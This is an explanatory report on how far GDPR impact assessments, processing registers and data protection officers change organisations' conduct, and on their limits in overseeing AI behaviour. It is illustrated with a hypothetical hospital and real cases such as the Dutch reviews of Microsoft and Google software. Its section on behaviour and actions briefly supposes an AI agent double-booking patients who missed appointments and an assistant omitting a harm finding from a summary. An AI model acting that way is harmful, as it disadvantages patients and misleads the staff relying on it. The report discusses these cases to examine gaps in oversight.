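# What data protection tools can and cannot do for the oversight of AI behaviour

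## What are impact assessments, processing registers and data protection officers?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. It has applied since 25 May 2018, and Britain has a close counterpart, the UK GDPR. The GDPR requires organisations to monitor their own use of personal data in three ways. They must assess risky uses in writing before those uses begin, keep a register of how they use personal data, and in many cases appoint a data protection officer to advise and check them from the inside.

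Policymakers and companies now also use all three tools to oversee artificial intelligence. For example, Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which is similar to the GDPR's own assessment. Whether this makes sense depends on how much the tools changed what organisations do with personal data, and on whether they can help oversee an AI system's behaviour, which their drafters did not have in mind.

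### What the GDPR regulates

Data protection law applies to processing, which covers anything an organisation does with personal data, from collecting them to deleting them. Storing a phone number counts, and so does looking it up. The organisation that decides why and how to process the data is the controller, and has most of the legal duties. A company that handles data on the controller's behalf, such as a cloud provider, is a processor and has fewer duties.

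Under Article 5's rule of purpose limitation, organisations must collect personal data for stated purposes and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. For example, a hospital that takes a phone number to confirm an appointment cannot pass it to a fundraising company just because the number is already on file.

The GDPR leaves much of the policing to the controller because the earlier approach disappointed. The 1995 directive it replaced put organisations under a general duty to notify regulators of their processing. According to Recital 89 of the GDPR, this created administrative and financial burdens and did not always improve data protection. The GDPR abolished the duty and moved the paperwork inside the organisation. Article 5(2) now makes the controller responsible for following the rules and for being able to prove it, a principle lawyers call accountability.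 The practical argument for this is that no regulator has the staff to inspect every database in a country, while an organisation can at least find out what it does with its own data. The drawback is that the people who write the risk assessment usually want the project to go ahead. The officer's independence and the duty to consult the regulator are meant to offset that conflict of interest.

In an invented example, a public hospital with 3,000 staff buys appointment software that runs on the supplier's servers. The software holds patients' names, phone numbers, clinics and reasons for referral. It texts reminders and scores each patient on how likely they are to miss the appointment. The hospital is the controller and the supplier is a processor.

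### The impact assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) treats the DPIA as the European legal version of an older and broader practice, the privacy impact assessment (PIA). PIAs became steadily more common from the mid-1990s, with official handbooks in countries such as New Zealand and Australia.

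Article 35(3) names three cases that always require a DPIA:

- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects
- large-scale processing of criminal records or of "special categories" of data, such as health, religion or political opinions
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places

These are examples, and national regulators publish longer lists. For less clear cases, *Data Protection Impact Assessments*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists ten criteria from the Article 29 Working Party, the group of European regulators that existed before the GDPR. They include scoring, sensitive data, large scale, vulnerable people and new technology. As a rule of thumb, processing that meets two of them needs a DPIA, so the hospital's software, which meets at least four, would need one. A controller that disagrees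 should write down why.

The assessment has to come before the processing. The Irish guide advises starting as early as practical, but says the very beginning may be too soon, because a project can't be assessed until its goals and roughly how it will work are known. The guide also assumes that the assessment covers a defined project.

Article 35(7) sets four minimum contents. In the hospital they might look like this:

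1. **A description of the planned processing and its purposes.** The project team traces each item of data from the referral letter to the supplier's server and on to the patient's phone.
2. **An assessment of necessity and proportionality.** The supplier does not need the reason for referral in order to send a reminder, so the team asks why the software should hold it at all.
3. **An assessment of the risks to people.** A text that names the HIV clinic could appear on a phone that a patient shares with relatives. The missed-appointment score could count against people with unstable housing.
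4. **The measures planned to address those risks and to show compliance.** The hospital strips the reason for referral from the data feed, removes clinic names from the texts, and allows staff to use the score only to send an extra reminder.

The controller chooses the form of the DPIA beyond these minimum contents. It can delegate the work but stays accountable for the result. If it has a data protection officer, it must seek that officer's advice, and the Irish guide says that both the advice and the decisions that followed should be recorded. Where appropriate, the controller must also seek the views of the people affected or their representatives. It can go against the officer's advice or these views, and the GDPR does not require it to publish the finished DPIA.

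A DPIA can go out of date. Article 35(11) requires the controller, where necessary, to review whether the processing still matches the assessment, "at least" when the risk changes. The Irish guide gives examples of such changes, such as a new technology, a new purpose, or a shift in society that leaves new groups open to discrimination. It also relays the Working Party's recommendation to reassess every DPIA after three years, or sooner if circumstances change quickly, but this is good practice; the Article sets no interval. If the hospital's supplier issues an update that uses the score to offer some patients worse time slots, the risk has changed and a review is due, but someone at the hospital has to notice the update first.

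The last legal step is prior consultation. If the DPIA shows that a risk would remain high despite the planned safeguards, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before processing starts. For example, if the supplier cannot hide the psychiatric clinic's bookings from its own support staff, and the hospital finds no way round this, the hospital must drop that part of the project or consult the authority. If the authority thinks the plan would break the law, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice, plus six more for complex cases, and it can also ban the processing. This is the only step that involves an outsider with the power to stop the processing, and the controller largely decides whether to reach it, because a hospital that rates its remaining risk as "medium" has no duty to consult.

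### The processing register

Article 30 requires a record of processing activities, or processing register. A DPIA examines one risky project in depth, whereas the register describes each of the organisation's processing activities in a few lines. The hospital's entry for the new software could read as follows.

| Field in Article 30(1) | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|
| Names and contact details of the controller and its officer | The hospital; the officer's email address |
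| Purposes | Booking appointments and reminding patients |
| Categories of people and of data | Patients; names, phone numbers, clinics, missed-appointment scores |
| Categories of recipients | The software supplier |
| Transfers outside the EU, with safeguards in some cases | None |
| Time limits for erasure, where possible | Two years after the last appointment |
| General description of security measures, where possible | Encryption; separate staff logins for each clinic |

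The reason for referral does not appear, because the DPIA led the hospital to remove it. The supplier, as a processor, keeps its own shorter register. Both must show their registers to the regulator on request, but neither has to make them public. The fields list data and purposes, but don't cover how accurate the missed-appointment score is or for which patients it goes wrong.

Article 30(5) exempts organisations with fewer than 250 staff, and then takes most of the exemption back. A small organisation still needs a register for processing that is likely to pose a risk to people, that is more than occasional, or that involves special categories of data or criminal records. A ten-person firm that runs a monthly payroll processes personal data regularly and so falls outside the exemption for that activity. European regulators themselves conceded, in the EDPB's *Targeted modifications of the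 GDPR*, that the exemption had not always achieved its goal, though they defended the register as a help with other duties, such as telling people what happens to their data. (The EDPB, or European Data Protection Board, brings the national regulators together.)

### The data protection officer

Article 37 requires three groups to appoint a data protection officer (DPO): public bodies, except courts acting as courts; organisations whose core activities involve regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale; and organisations whose core activities involve large-scale processing of special categories of data or criminal records. The hospital must appoint one both because it is a public body and because of the health data it processes. The officer can be an employee or an outside contractor.

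Article 39 lists the data protection officer's tasks. The officer informs and advises the organisation about its duties and monitors whether it meets them, which includes staff training and audits. On request, the officer advises on a DPIA and then monitors how the organisation carries it out. The officer also cooperates with the regulator and acts as its point of contact.

Article 38 protects the officer by requiring the controller to involve them properly and in good time in every data protection matter, and to provide the resources for the job. The controller may not instruct the officer on how to perform their tasks, or dismiss or penalise them for performing those tasks. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. They may have other duties if these create no conflict of interest. In practice, this would rule out appointing the hospital's head of IT, who chose the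 software and would be judging that choice.

The officer is protected in carrying out their tasks but cannot veto a decision. If the officer tells the hospital's board that the missed-appointment score is a bad idea, the board can still switch it on.

The three tools work best when each informs the others. The purchasing department adds the new software to the register. The officer reads the entry, sees that it involves health data and asks for a DPIA. After the DPIA, the organisation changes what the software collects and updates the register entry. Eighteen months later, a manager wants to use the patient list to advertise a private clinic. The officer sees that advertising is not among the purposes in the register, and raises both purpose limitation and the need for a review. If a patient complains to the regulator, the officer can answer with a register entry and a DPIA that agree with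 each other. But this process fails easily. If a department signs up for the software with a credit card and tells nobody, the register has no entry for the officer to read.

Similar duties exist outside Europe. US federal agencies have had to carry out privacy impact assessments (PIAs) since 2002, and the data protection laws of India, China and Brazil provide for impact assessments and a designated officer.

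### The law as it stands in December 2026

In 2025, the European Commission proposed two sets of changes to the GDPR, which it described as simplification. Neither had taken effect by early December 2026.

The Omnibus IV package, from May 2025, would exempt more organisations from keeping a register. The Commission wanted to exempt those with fewer than 750 staff unless their processing was likely to pose a high risk, as the EDPS (2025), the supervisor of the EU's own institutions, explained. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, later agreed on a higher figure. In late November 2026 Parliament voted to raise the threshold to 1,000 staff, and Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD* (2026) reports that obligations remain for high-risk activities. The Council must still formally adopt the package, according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up*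 (2026). Until then the 250-staff rule applies. The hospital would need its register under either rule.

The Digital Omnibus, from November 2025, goes further but is at an earlier stage. Article 33 currently gives a controller 72 hours to report a data breach to the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The Commission proposed that controllers report only high-risk breaches, within 96 hours. Under its changes to Article 35, EU-wide lists of processing that does and does not need a DPIA would replace the national ones, and there would be a common template. A proposed change to Article 37 concerned only the duty to send the officer's contact details to the regulator. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, dropped that change.

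The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Parliament still had no position when White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the agreement the next day, and talks between the two can begin only once it has one. Articles 33, 35 and 37 therefore remain unchanged. The member states also rejected the Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data. That may matter more for the three tools than any of the amendments aimed at them, because the duties do not apply to information outside the definition.

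### Behaviour, capabilities and actions

Now suppose the supplier adds an AI assistant to the appointment software. Three terms describe problems this could cause that would not be obvious from a list of data and purposes.

Model behaviour is what an AI model outputs or does across the range of inputs it receives. For example, an AI assistant that books clinic appointments might book correctly for patients who write fluently but send those who write in broken English to the wrong clinic.

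An emergent capability is an ability that developers did not specify or foresee and that someone finds during or after training. For example, staff might discover that the assistant can infer from booking patterns which patients are pregnant.

Goal-directed action is the series of steps that an AI agent chooses and takes to pursue a goal, often with software tools, rather than following steps someone wrote in advance. An agent meant to reduce empty appointment slots might start double-booking patients who have missed appointments before. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates a model's output from an agent's decision and its action. Here the output is the prediction that a patient will not come, the decision is to double-book, and the action is adding a second name to the calendar. A hospital could check every prediction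 for accuracy and still not know about the double-booking.

### What counts as changed conduct

Evidence on whether these tools work comes in four grades: an organisation produced a document, it changed a design, it stopped a project, or harm to people fell. Only the last three count as changed conduct.

For example, the hospital's DPIA may describe the shared-phone problem fully, but if the texts still name the HIV clinic, patients are as exposed as they were before it was written. Symbolic compliance means producing the documents and creating the posts that a law calls for without changing the conduct it aims at. It is fair to judge a PIA by whether conduct changes, because the definition that Iwaya and colleagues adopt from the privacy researcher David Wright includes taking "remedial actions" to avoid or reduce harm. An assessment that leads to no action where action was needed therefore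 fails by its own definition.

Documents can have delayed value. A regulator can use a DPIA years later to show that a company knew about a risk, and a good register speeds up the response to a breach. The benefit arrives, and can be counted, when the regulator acts or the response improves.

The better grades also have problems. A stopped project may have been a good one, a changed design may protect nobody, and harm can fall for reasons unrelated to any assessment. The hospital, for example, might have removed the clinic names from its texts after the first complaint, even without an assessment. The most convincing evidence would come from comparing similar projects with and without an assessment, or from tracing a particular change to a particular piece of advice.

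## Have impact assessments changed what organisations do?

Impact assessments have changed some widely used products and government systems, but nobody knows how often. Most of the research consists of case studies and practitioners' accounts of their own work, and most organisations do not publish their assessments.

### What the research can support

The broadest look at the evidence is a scoping review by Iwaya and colleagues of published research on PIAs in real use. They searched four scientific databases in November 2023, found 746 records and included 45 studies in the review. Thirty of these contained primary research, of which 28 used qualitative methods such as case studies and interviews and only four used surveys (two used both). Seventeen of the 45 were first-hand accounts, including some from Nokia, Siemens and Vodafone.

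The studies do report benefits. Teams that have to trace their data and justify each use notice problems they would otherwise miss, and problems are cheaper to fix at the design stage than during testing. But the most commonly reported benefit was help with legal compliance and with talking to regulators, which an organisation can get without changing what it does. The studies also describe failures. Organisations wrote PIAs after they had settled the design, or left them unused. Consultants relied for income on the clients whose projects they were judging. One practitioner described clients who wanted the final report to mask the core issues so that critics could make less use of it.

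Iwaya and colleagues sort all this into 13 positive and 17 negative themes, but those counts don't show whether the findings are negative overall. Forty-three studies contributed to the positive themes and 39 to the negative ones, so at least 37 reported both. The studies also can't show that an assessment caused a change, because none is a controlled comparison of projects with and without one, and organisations that assess carefully probably already care more about privacy. Most of the qualitative studies don't explain how the researchers analysed their material, and most of the surveys questioned whoever was easy to reach. The exception got answers from 17 of the 27 national regulators in the EU, but these were mainly opinions.

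### Two agencies and one radio chip

The closest thing to a comparison comes from the United States. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) looks at two federal departments that planned to put the same basic technology into travel documents, at about the same time and under the same PIA law. Both chose radio frequency identification (RFID), which uses a chip that a device can read from a distance. Official guidance told both departments to identify threats to privacy, discuss alternatives and explain their final design.

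The State Department wanted to put a radio chip in every new US passport, holding the printed details and a digital copy of the photograph. The obvious danger was "skimming", in which a stranger with a reader picks up the data without the holder's knowledge, or learns that a passer-by is American. Officials were discussing this by January 2003, yet the department's PIA was only a page and a half long and didn't mention the radio technology, any risks or any alternatives. The department ordered tests of the chip's vulnerability only in February 2005, months after finishing the PIA. That same month it proposed a rule that rejected encryption, arguing that the chip held only what anyone could read on the passport's data page.

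The passport did become safer. Amid public criticism, the department added shielding material to the cover, a code that locks out unauthorised readers, and encrypted transmission, and the launch slipped by a year. But the PIA did not prompt these changes, since it had not mentioned the problem. Anyone who checked only that the department had a PIA and that the design later improved would have wrongly attributed the improvement to the PIA.

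The Department of Homeland Security planned to put chips in the forms that foreign visitors carry, to record when they left by land. Bamberger and Mulligan describe its privacy impact assessments (PIAs), which ran to more than 40 pages and set out the system's architecture, its data flows, and the threats to privacy with a remedy for each. The chip was to hold only a number, while the visitor's details stayed in a database. The department's privacy officer also met privacy and immigration groups, and the department used points they raised to revise the design and later PIAs.

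The department abandoned the chips in 2007. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the PIA process contributed greatly to this decision, but the department's stated reason was that the system could not serve its main purpose. Congress's auditors had noted that a chip in a form can't show that the person leaving is the person who arrived. The case is therefore decent evidence that a PIA shaped a design, but much weaker evidence that one stopped a project.

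Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the difference between the departments to expertise, independence and outside scrutiny. Homeland Security's privacy officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, reported directly to the head of the department and kept the White House from editing her office's PIAs. She hired technologists as well as lawyers and placed privacy staff inside individual programmes, including this one. She also won support for an outside committee of privacy and security experts, to whom officials had to explain their projects. At the State Department, the assistant secretary for administration was responsible for privacy alongside many other duties.

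This account is plausible, but two cases can't separate these causes from one another or from other differences between the cases. Homeland Security was a new department without settled habits, and Kelly was one of the people the researchers interviewed. The department also did badly in other respects. By the agencies' own figures for 2006, 76% of its systems that needed a PIA lacked a complete and current one, compared with 16% of such systems across the federal government. It had also developed a data-mining tool, ADVISE, without assessing its privacy risks. The State Department reported PIAs for 151% of its systems, apparently because it counted them differently.

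An older law gives some support to the point about outside scrutiny. Congress roughly modelled the PIA on the environmental impact statement, which it had required of federal agencies since 1969. Many agencies resisted those statements until a White House council issued detailed rules and courts began to halt projects whose statements fell short. As of 2008, nobody had challenged a PIA in court.

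### What European organisations produce

Two surveys give an idea of what organisations have produced since the GDPR took effect, though neither measured whether their projects changed.

In February 2020, just over a year after the EU's own institutions came under matching rules, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2020) asked them about their data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) and received 40 replies. Only four of 39 institutions had finished more than two DPIAs. Institutions sent in 17 complete DPIAs, which ranged from 5 to 55 pages. Some had treated the preliminary check on whether they needed a DPIA as a box-ticking exercise, and one had answered "no" to every item without explanation.

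The most revealing examples were DPIAs for security cameras, which covered risks to buildings although the law requires an assessment of risks to people. Several institutions have buildings on the likely routes of political demonstrations, and some of their DPIAs listed the demonstrators as a security risk. Almost none considered that the cameras might discourage people from demonstrating, even though the EDPS's guidance had identified that danger.

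Institutions had different views on whether DPIAs were useful. One said its DPIA had helped the controller think through the processing and improve it. Another wrote that its controllers saw no benefit and carried out DPIAs only because the data protection officer insisted. One officer reported seeing colleagues tone down risks, or choose safeguards to suit the institution, without recording why. The respondents were writing to their own regulator, so their complaints are probably more reliable than their praise.

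The second survey is more recent but smaller. Hansen, Runge and colleagues (2026), in *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox*, collected 29 usable replies in March and April 2025 from people who had taken part in DPIAs. The researchers, from the University of Oslo, the Fraunhofer Institute and Karlstad University, asked how organisations carry them out:

| Practice or difficulty | Share of respondents |
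|---|---|
| Review the DPIA at least once a year | 55% |
| Review it when the process changes | 59% |
| Never review it | 7% |
| Include a representative of the people affected in the team | 17% |
| Publish the results | 7% |
| Name the complexity of the processing as a main challenge | 79% |
| Name lack of time as a main challenge | 59% |

The 7% is two of the 29 respondents. Hansen and colleagues recruited through professional networks, so the sample probably leans towards organisations that take DPIAs seriously, and ordinary practice may well be worse. Over half of the respondents rated their own DPIAs good or very good, but the researchers did not examine any of those DPIAs, so the ratings show only how confident the respondents were in them.

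### How the Dutch government changed Office and Workspace

The strongest evidence that a DPIA can change a product comes from the Netherlands. SLM Rijk, a unit of the justice ministry, negotiates with large software suppliers for all of central government, which has about 300,000 digital workplaces. It commissioned DPIAs of Microsoft's and Google's office software, published them, and then checked whether the companies had kept their promises.

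The first assessment, in 2018, examined the diagnostic data that Microsoft Office collects about how people use it. *Brief van de ministers van Justitie en Veiligheid en van Binnenlandse Zaken* (Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, 2019), a letter to parliament, reported that Office was sending data about its users to a database in the United States, in breach of the GDPR. In October 2018 Microsoft agreed to an improvement plan. By the end of April 2019 it had delivered a version that let administrators cut the data to a minimum and inspect what the software collected. SLM Rijk had this version tested and accepted it, and Microsoft made the changes available to its enterprise customers worldwide.

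The Dutch state also got a better contract. Privacy Company, the consultancy that carried out the assessments, reported in *New DPIA on Microsoft Office and Windows software* (2019) that Microsoft had used the data for eight purposes but could now use them for only three: providing and improving the service, keeping it up to date, and keeping it secure. The contract ruled out profiling, market research and advertising unless the customer asked for them, and provided for a yearly audit. At first these terms covered only Dutch government bodies. Privacy Company later reported in *New research Microsoft Intune* that Microsoft had improved its data protection terms worldwide.

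Cause and effect are unusually easy to trace here because the government had a written finding, a dated plan, a new release and a retest. Microsoft (2019) itself attributed the changes to its discussions with the ministry and other customers.

The improvements did not cover every version of Microsoft's software. Privacy Company analysed data traffic and found that at least three of Microsoft's iPhone and iPad apps were sending usage data to an American marketing company that specialised in predicting people's behaviour. SLM Rijk told government bodies to avoid the mobile apps and the browser version for the time being. A year later, *Assessment MS Office 365 Web & apps* (Privacy Company, 2020) reported that Microsoft had promised measures against six high risks in these versions.

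Google took longer, and its case also tested prior consultation. A DPIA in mid-2020 found ten high risks in the office suite now called Google Workspace, and eight remained after months of talks (Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, 2021, *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid*). SLM Rijk therefore consulted the Dutch data protection authority in February 2021, as Article 36 requires. At the end of May, the authority advised the government not to start using Workspace until it could answer some fundamental questions about the software. Less than two weeks later, the justice minister told parliament that Google had promised to help resolve the issues and to be more open about its processing (Grapperhaus, 2021, *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid*).

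Google delivered its promised fixes in December 2022. SLM Rijk found considerable progress but some remaining risks, according to the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security's *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2023), and the two sides agreed a second plan with a deadline of 9 June 2023. Nas and Terra (2024), the consultants who checked the fixes, concluded in *Updated verification report Google Workspace Enterprise* that all nine high risks on an updated list were now gone or low, provided that government bodies followed some recommendations addressed to them. Google had built a tool that shows administrators the previous 24 hours of diagnostic data, switched off personalised advertising by default for new users, and accepted a contractual ban on using the data for advertising or profiling. Nas and Terra also found five new problems, which Google fixed or promised to fix.

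The Dutch government had this power because it was judging a supplier's data collection, from which it gained nothing, and because it was a large enough customer for a refusal to hurt the supplier. In an ordinary DPIA, an organisation judges a project that it wants to go ahead. The government would have lost little by refusing Google, because it was considering Workspace only as a possible future alternative to Microsoft's software, according to Privacy Company's *Dutch Government Consults Data Protection Authority on Privacy Risks of Google Workspace*. It was in a weaker position with Microsoft, since almost every government body already used Office, but it could still avoid using the mobile apps and the browser version.

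The regulator probably mattered too. The buyer's talks with Google had removed only two of the ten high risks, and the plan to deal with the rest came after the authority's advice. The timing doesn't prove this, because schools and universities were also pressing Google over the same problems. They were less free to stop using Google's products, because 52% of Dutch primary schools used Workspace, according to the *Update DPIA report Google Workspace for Education* (2021). They negotiated together, with the possibility that the regulator would take enforcement action.

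A smaller buyer, such as the hospital with 3,000 staff, might find the same flaws in its office software and be unable to get the supplier to change anything. But it can benefit from changes that a larger buyer has already won. Suppliers have also found that a good result helps sales. Google Cloud, for example, announced the outcome of a later Dutch DPIA of its cloud services as "a major milestone". Dutch public bodies have since assessed Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, in a similar way.

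All of this counts as a change in design. Nobody measured whether it reduced harm to civil servants or pupils, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure harm from diagnostic data.

### A deficient assessment and an automated one

In 2017 South Wales Police began using live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, took the force to court. The force had written a DPIA, as the police counterpart of Article 35 required. In 2019 the High Court found the DPIA adequate.

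In August 2020 the Court of Appeal disagreed, holding in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* that the rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, so the scanning violated the right to private life. Because the force had written its DPIA on the assumption that there was no violation, it had failed to assess the risks to people's rights properly or to plan measures against them. The judges also found that the force had never satisfied itself that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias, but they dealt with this under equality law, not the duty to carry out a DPIA.

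The case shows that a court can judge the reasoning in a DPIA, not only whether one exists, which no court had done with an American PIA by 2008. But the ruling came three years after the first scans, and only because someone was willing to sue. The court only declared that the force had acted unlawfully, so the force could use the technology again once it had corrected the failings.

Meta, by contrast, planned to automate up to 90% of its risk reviews of new features and other product changes, according to internal documents reported by NPR in May 2025. Privacy is a central part of these reviews, though they also cover other risks, and a 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission requires Meta to review its products for privacy. Previously, staff reviewers had to approve changes before launch. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive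 an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of risks and requirements. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met the requirements.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues, but the documents showed that it was also considering automation for sensitive areas such as risks to young people. NPR reported the plan, not its results, so its report doesn't show whether automated reviews miss more than human ones did. Automated reviews might do better on routine changes, since repetition doesn't make software less careful. The concern is that the system depends on the information the product team chooses to give it, whereas a human reviewer can doubt an answer, ask to see the feature working and delay the launch.

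### When assessments changed designs

Where an assessment did change a design, someone who did not own the project could delay it. In the Netherlands this was the buyer and later the regulator. At Homeland Security it was an officer who had direct access to the head of the department and the backing of a committee of outsiders. Outside critics got the State Department's passport design changed with hardly any help from the PIA, so pressure can work without a good assessment. There is little sign that a good assessment can change a design on its own.

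The assessors also needed facts of their own. Privacy Company could contradict Microsoft because it had recorded what the software sent. It found, for instance, little difference between two privacy settings that Microsoft had described as quite different. The State Department had no test results when it wrote its PIA, and the EU institutions with cameras had not considered the demonstrators.

A late DPIA can still be worth doing if someone has the power to insist on changes, so timing is less simple than the guidance suggests. It is easier to refuse a product before adopting it, as the Dutch government could with Workspace. But software is easier to alter after release than a printed passport, and Microsoft changed Office after it had been on government computers for years. Someone also has to check that the changes have been made. Without the second check, the Dutch government would have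 accepted Google's incomplete fixes as finished.

These conditions come from a handful of cases that we know about because somebody published the documents. When an engineer deletes a data field after a question from the data protection officer, the change goes unreported, so small successes may be much more common than they appear in the research. The GDPR ensures only some of the conditions. For example, it specifies when a DPIA is due but doesn't require anyone to test the software.

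## Have registers changed what organisations do?

Registers have made organisations write a great deal down, but it is hard to show that this has changed what organisations do. One reason is that a register entry doesn't have to recommend any action. A DPIA ends with a list of measures, so someone can check later whether the organisation took them, whereas the hospital's register entry for its appointment software contains no recommendations to check.

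A register's effect also depends on who reads it. The processing register is an internal document that the regulator can ask to see, so any effect it has comes mostly from the organisation's own staff learning something they didn't know. Several governments also run public registers of algorithms or AI systems. Journalists, campaigners and the people affected can read these and object.

### What it takes to keep a processing register

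Huth, Vilser and colleagues surveyed 38 data protection officers for *Empirical Task Analysis of Data Protection Management* in August and September 2019, about 15 months after the GDPR took effect. Fifteen were in-house and 23 were outside contractors. The officers rated the complexity of nine of their tasks from 1 to 5. Keeping the register scored 3.05, in the middle of the range, while DPIAs scored highest at 3.47. The register took between 10% and 14% of an officer's working time on average, or a little over half a day in a full-time week. This excludes the time departments spend supplying the information.

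The officers also chose up to two of the worst problems for each task. For the register, the most common was a lack of practical guidelines. About a fifth said they had no overall view of the organisation's systems, and about a fifth said they had too little information about individual processing activities, though some may have chosen both. Lack of information about individual activities was also a common problem when officers checked whether existing processing was lawful, reviewed new projects or answered requests from the public.

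This partly supports the case for registers. Officers struggled with their other duties because they didn't know what their organisations were doing with data, which is the problem an inventory should solve. But most of these officers presumably had a register by then, and many still lacked the information, so a register can be formally complete and still have too little detail to be useful.

Huth and colleagues recruited through professional networks and personal contacts when the GDPR was still new, so their percentages are only a rough guide. The percentages also measure effort and difficulty, not results. A study of results would record how often organisations deleted data, cancelled a contract or dropped a project because somebody had filled in a register entry.

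### The dispute over smaller firms

The plan to exempt more firms from keeping a register has forced both sides to explain what they think registers are for.

The European Commission argues that a firm growing past 250 staff faces a sudden increase in obligations, which can discourage it from growing. Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law, reproduces this argument. The Commission counted nearly 38,000 companies that would qualify under its original limits on staff and on turnover or assets, and the higher limits agreed since then may allow more to qualify.

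The exemption's savings are harder to determine. První zprávy's *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026) gives the Commission's estimate as €380 million a year, but that figure also covers changes to the rules on capital markets, batteries and fluorinated gases, among other things. If all of it went to the 38,000 companies, each would save about €10,000 a year, and only part of that would come from the register. The estimate therefore can't show that registers are a heavy burden, though a firm that gets nothing from its register would be right to resent even a small burden.

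Opponents say that a firm can't follow the rest of the law without an inventory. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, argues that keeping records helps companies understand their own processing and make the right legal decisions about it, including when they use AI. The data protection regulators took a middle position. EDPB and EDPS (2025) encouraged firms that no longer had to keep a register to support their compliance in some other suitable way. They also asked why the limit should be 750 staff when, as the EDPB noted, the Commission had first considered 500.

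A patient's request for a copy of everything a hospital holds about them illustrates the inventory argument. The data may be spread across the appointment software, a complaints spreadsheet and an app that the physiotherapists bought. With a good register, the data protection officer knows whom to ask, instead of having to email every department and hope for replies.

To use the exemption, a firm must know what processing it does, because it can't judge the risk of processing it doesn't know about. *A view from Brussels*, Roccia's opinion piece for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, concludes that the change will do "barely anything" for these companies. They must still work out which processing is high-risk and carry out DPIAs where the law requires them. A firm that must appoint a data protection officer will also have to keep its register, unless the processing is incidental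 to its main business and unlikely to pose a high risk. Public authorities get no exemption. Roccia expects many firms to keep records of at least some of their processing anyway, because the records are useful.

Some governments wanted to go much further. In March 2026, during talks on the Digital Omnibus, Germany asked for a way to exclude small and medium-sized firms, low-risk processing and some non-commercial activities from the GDPR altogether (Council of the EU, *DE's comments on GDPR/P2B*, 2026).

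The case for having an inventory is stronger than for making every firm keep one in the same format. A chain of bakeries with 300 staff learns nothing by writing down that it runs a payroll, but a software company of the same size might learn a lot if five of its teams have each bought their own marketing tools. A limit based on staff numbers treats both firms the same, and a test based on risk separates them only if they already know what they do with data.

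Neither side relies on a comparison of breaches or complaints at firms with and without registers. If the Council adopts the new limit, researchers could make one by comparing low-risk firms with 900 staff, which would no longer have to keep registers, with similar firms with 1,100 staff, which would still have to. They would need to start collecting data before the rule changes.

### One entry, field by field

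The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses risks in the EU's food supply. It gives all its staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook and other Office programs. The EU's own institutions follow a separate data protection law similar to the GDPR. Article 31 of that law requires them to keep a register like the one the GDPR requires, but also to publish it. Anyone can therefore read the entry for Copilot, which EFSA last updated in March 2026.

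| Field | EFSA's entry, in brief | Does it describe how Copilot behaves? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Controller | The responsible department; the data protection officer's address | No |
| 2. Who processes the data | All staff; Microsoft in limited cases, such as diagnostics and troubleshooting | No |
| 3. Purpose | Drafting, summarising, translating, coding help and similar tasks, but no uses that the AI Act classes as high-risk | No, it lists permitted uses |
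| 4. Legal basis | EFSA's public tasks, which it expects Copilot to help it do faster and better | Only as a claimed benefit, without a measurement |
| 5. People concerned | Staff, and anyone who appears in their files and messages | No |
| 6. Types of data | Potentially anything in prompts, files or answers; staff must review the output | Indirectly: the review implies that errors happen |
| 7. Recipients | Mainly the user; Copilot cannot draw on information that the user has no right to see | Yes, it sets a limit on what Copilot can use |
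| 8. Transfers abroad | Possible for troubleshooting or security | No |
| 9. Security | Storage in the EU, encryption, staff training on what AI can and can't do | Indirectly, through the training |
| 10. Retention | Content for up to 180 days after the subscription ends; users can delete their prompts and answers at any time | No |
| 11. Security officer consulted | The officer checked Copilot against security standards and wrote a security plan | No |
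| 12. Information given to people | A notice on the staff intranet | No |

This is a careful data protection record. It lists who might see the data and includes Microsoft's promise not to use EFSA's prompts and answers to train the underlying models. But only field 7 contains a testable statement about behaviour, and the entry gives no test result for it.

Suppose a scientist asks Copilot to summarise a pesticide study, and the summary leaves out the one finding of harm in rats. EFSA sensibly has a person review the output before sharing it, but the entry doesn't give the rate of such omissions, so readers can't tell how much the reviewer has to catch. Microsoft could also replace the language model behind Copilot with a newer one from the same developer without any field in the entry changing. Field 10 raises another problem, because any user can delete their part of the history of prompts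 and answers, which would be the best evidence of how Copilot behaved at EFSA.

The entry treats Copilot as a single tool. Practitioners are still debating whether that is the right level. In *How to track AI use and meet GDPR obligations effectively* (November 2026), Kadlecová and the consultant František Nonnemann compare recording AI by tool, by category of use or by individual use. Legal duties depend on what an organisation uses the tool for, so one entry per tool can combine harmless and risky uses. One entry per use is more precise, but where everyone in an organisation has Copilot, the register would never be finished. They suggest grouping similar uses into scenarios, screening new uses by risk and linking these records to the existing processing register.

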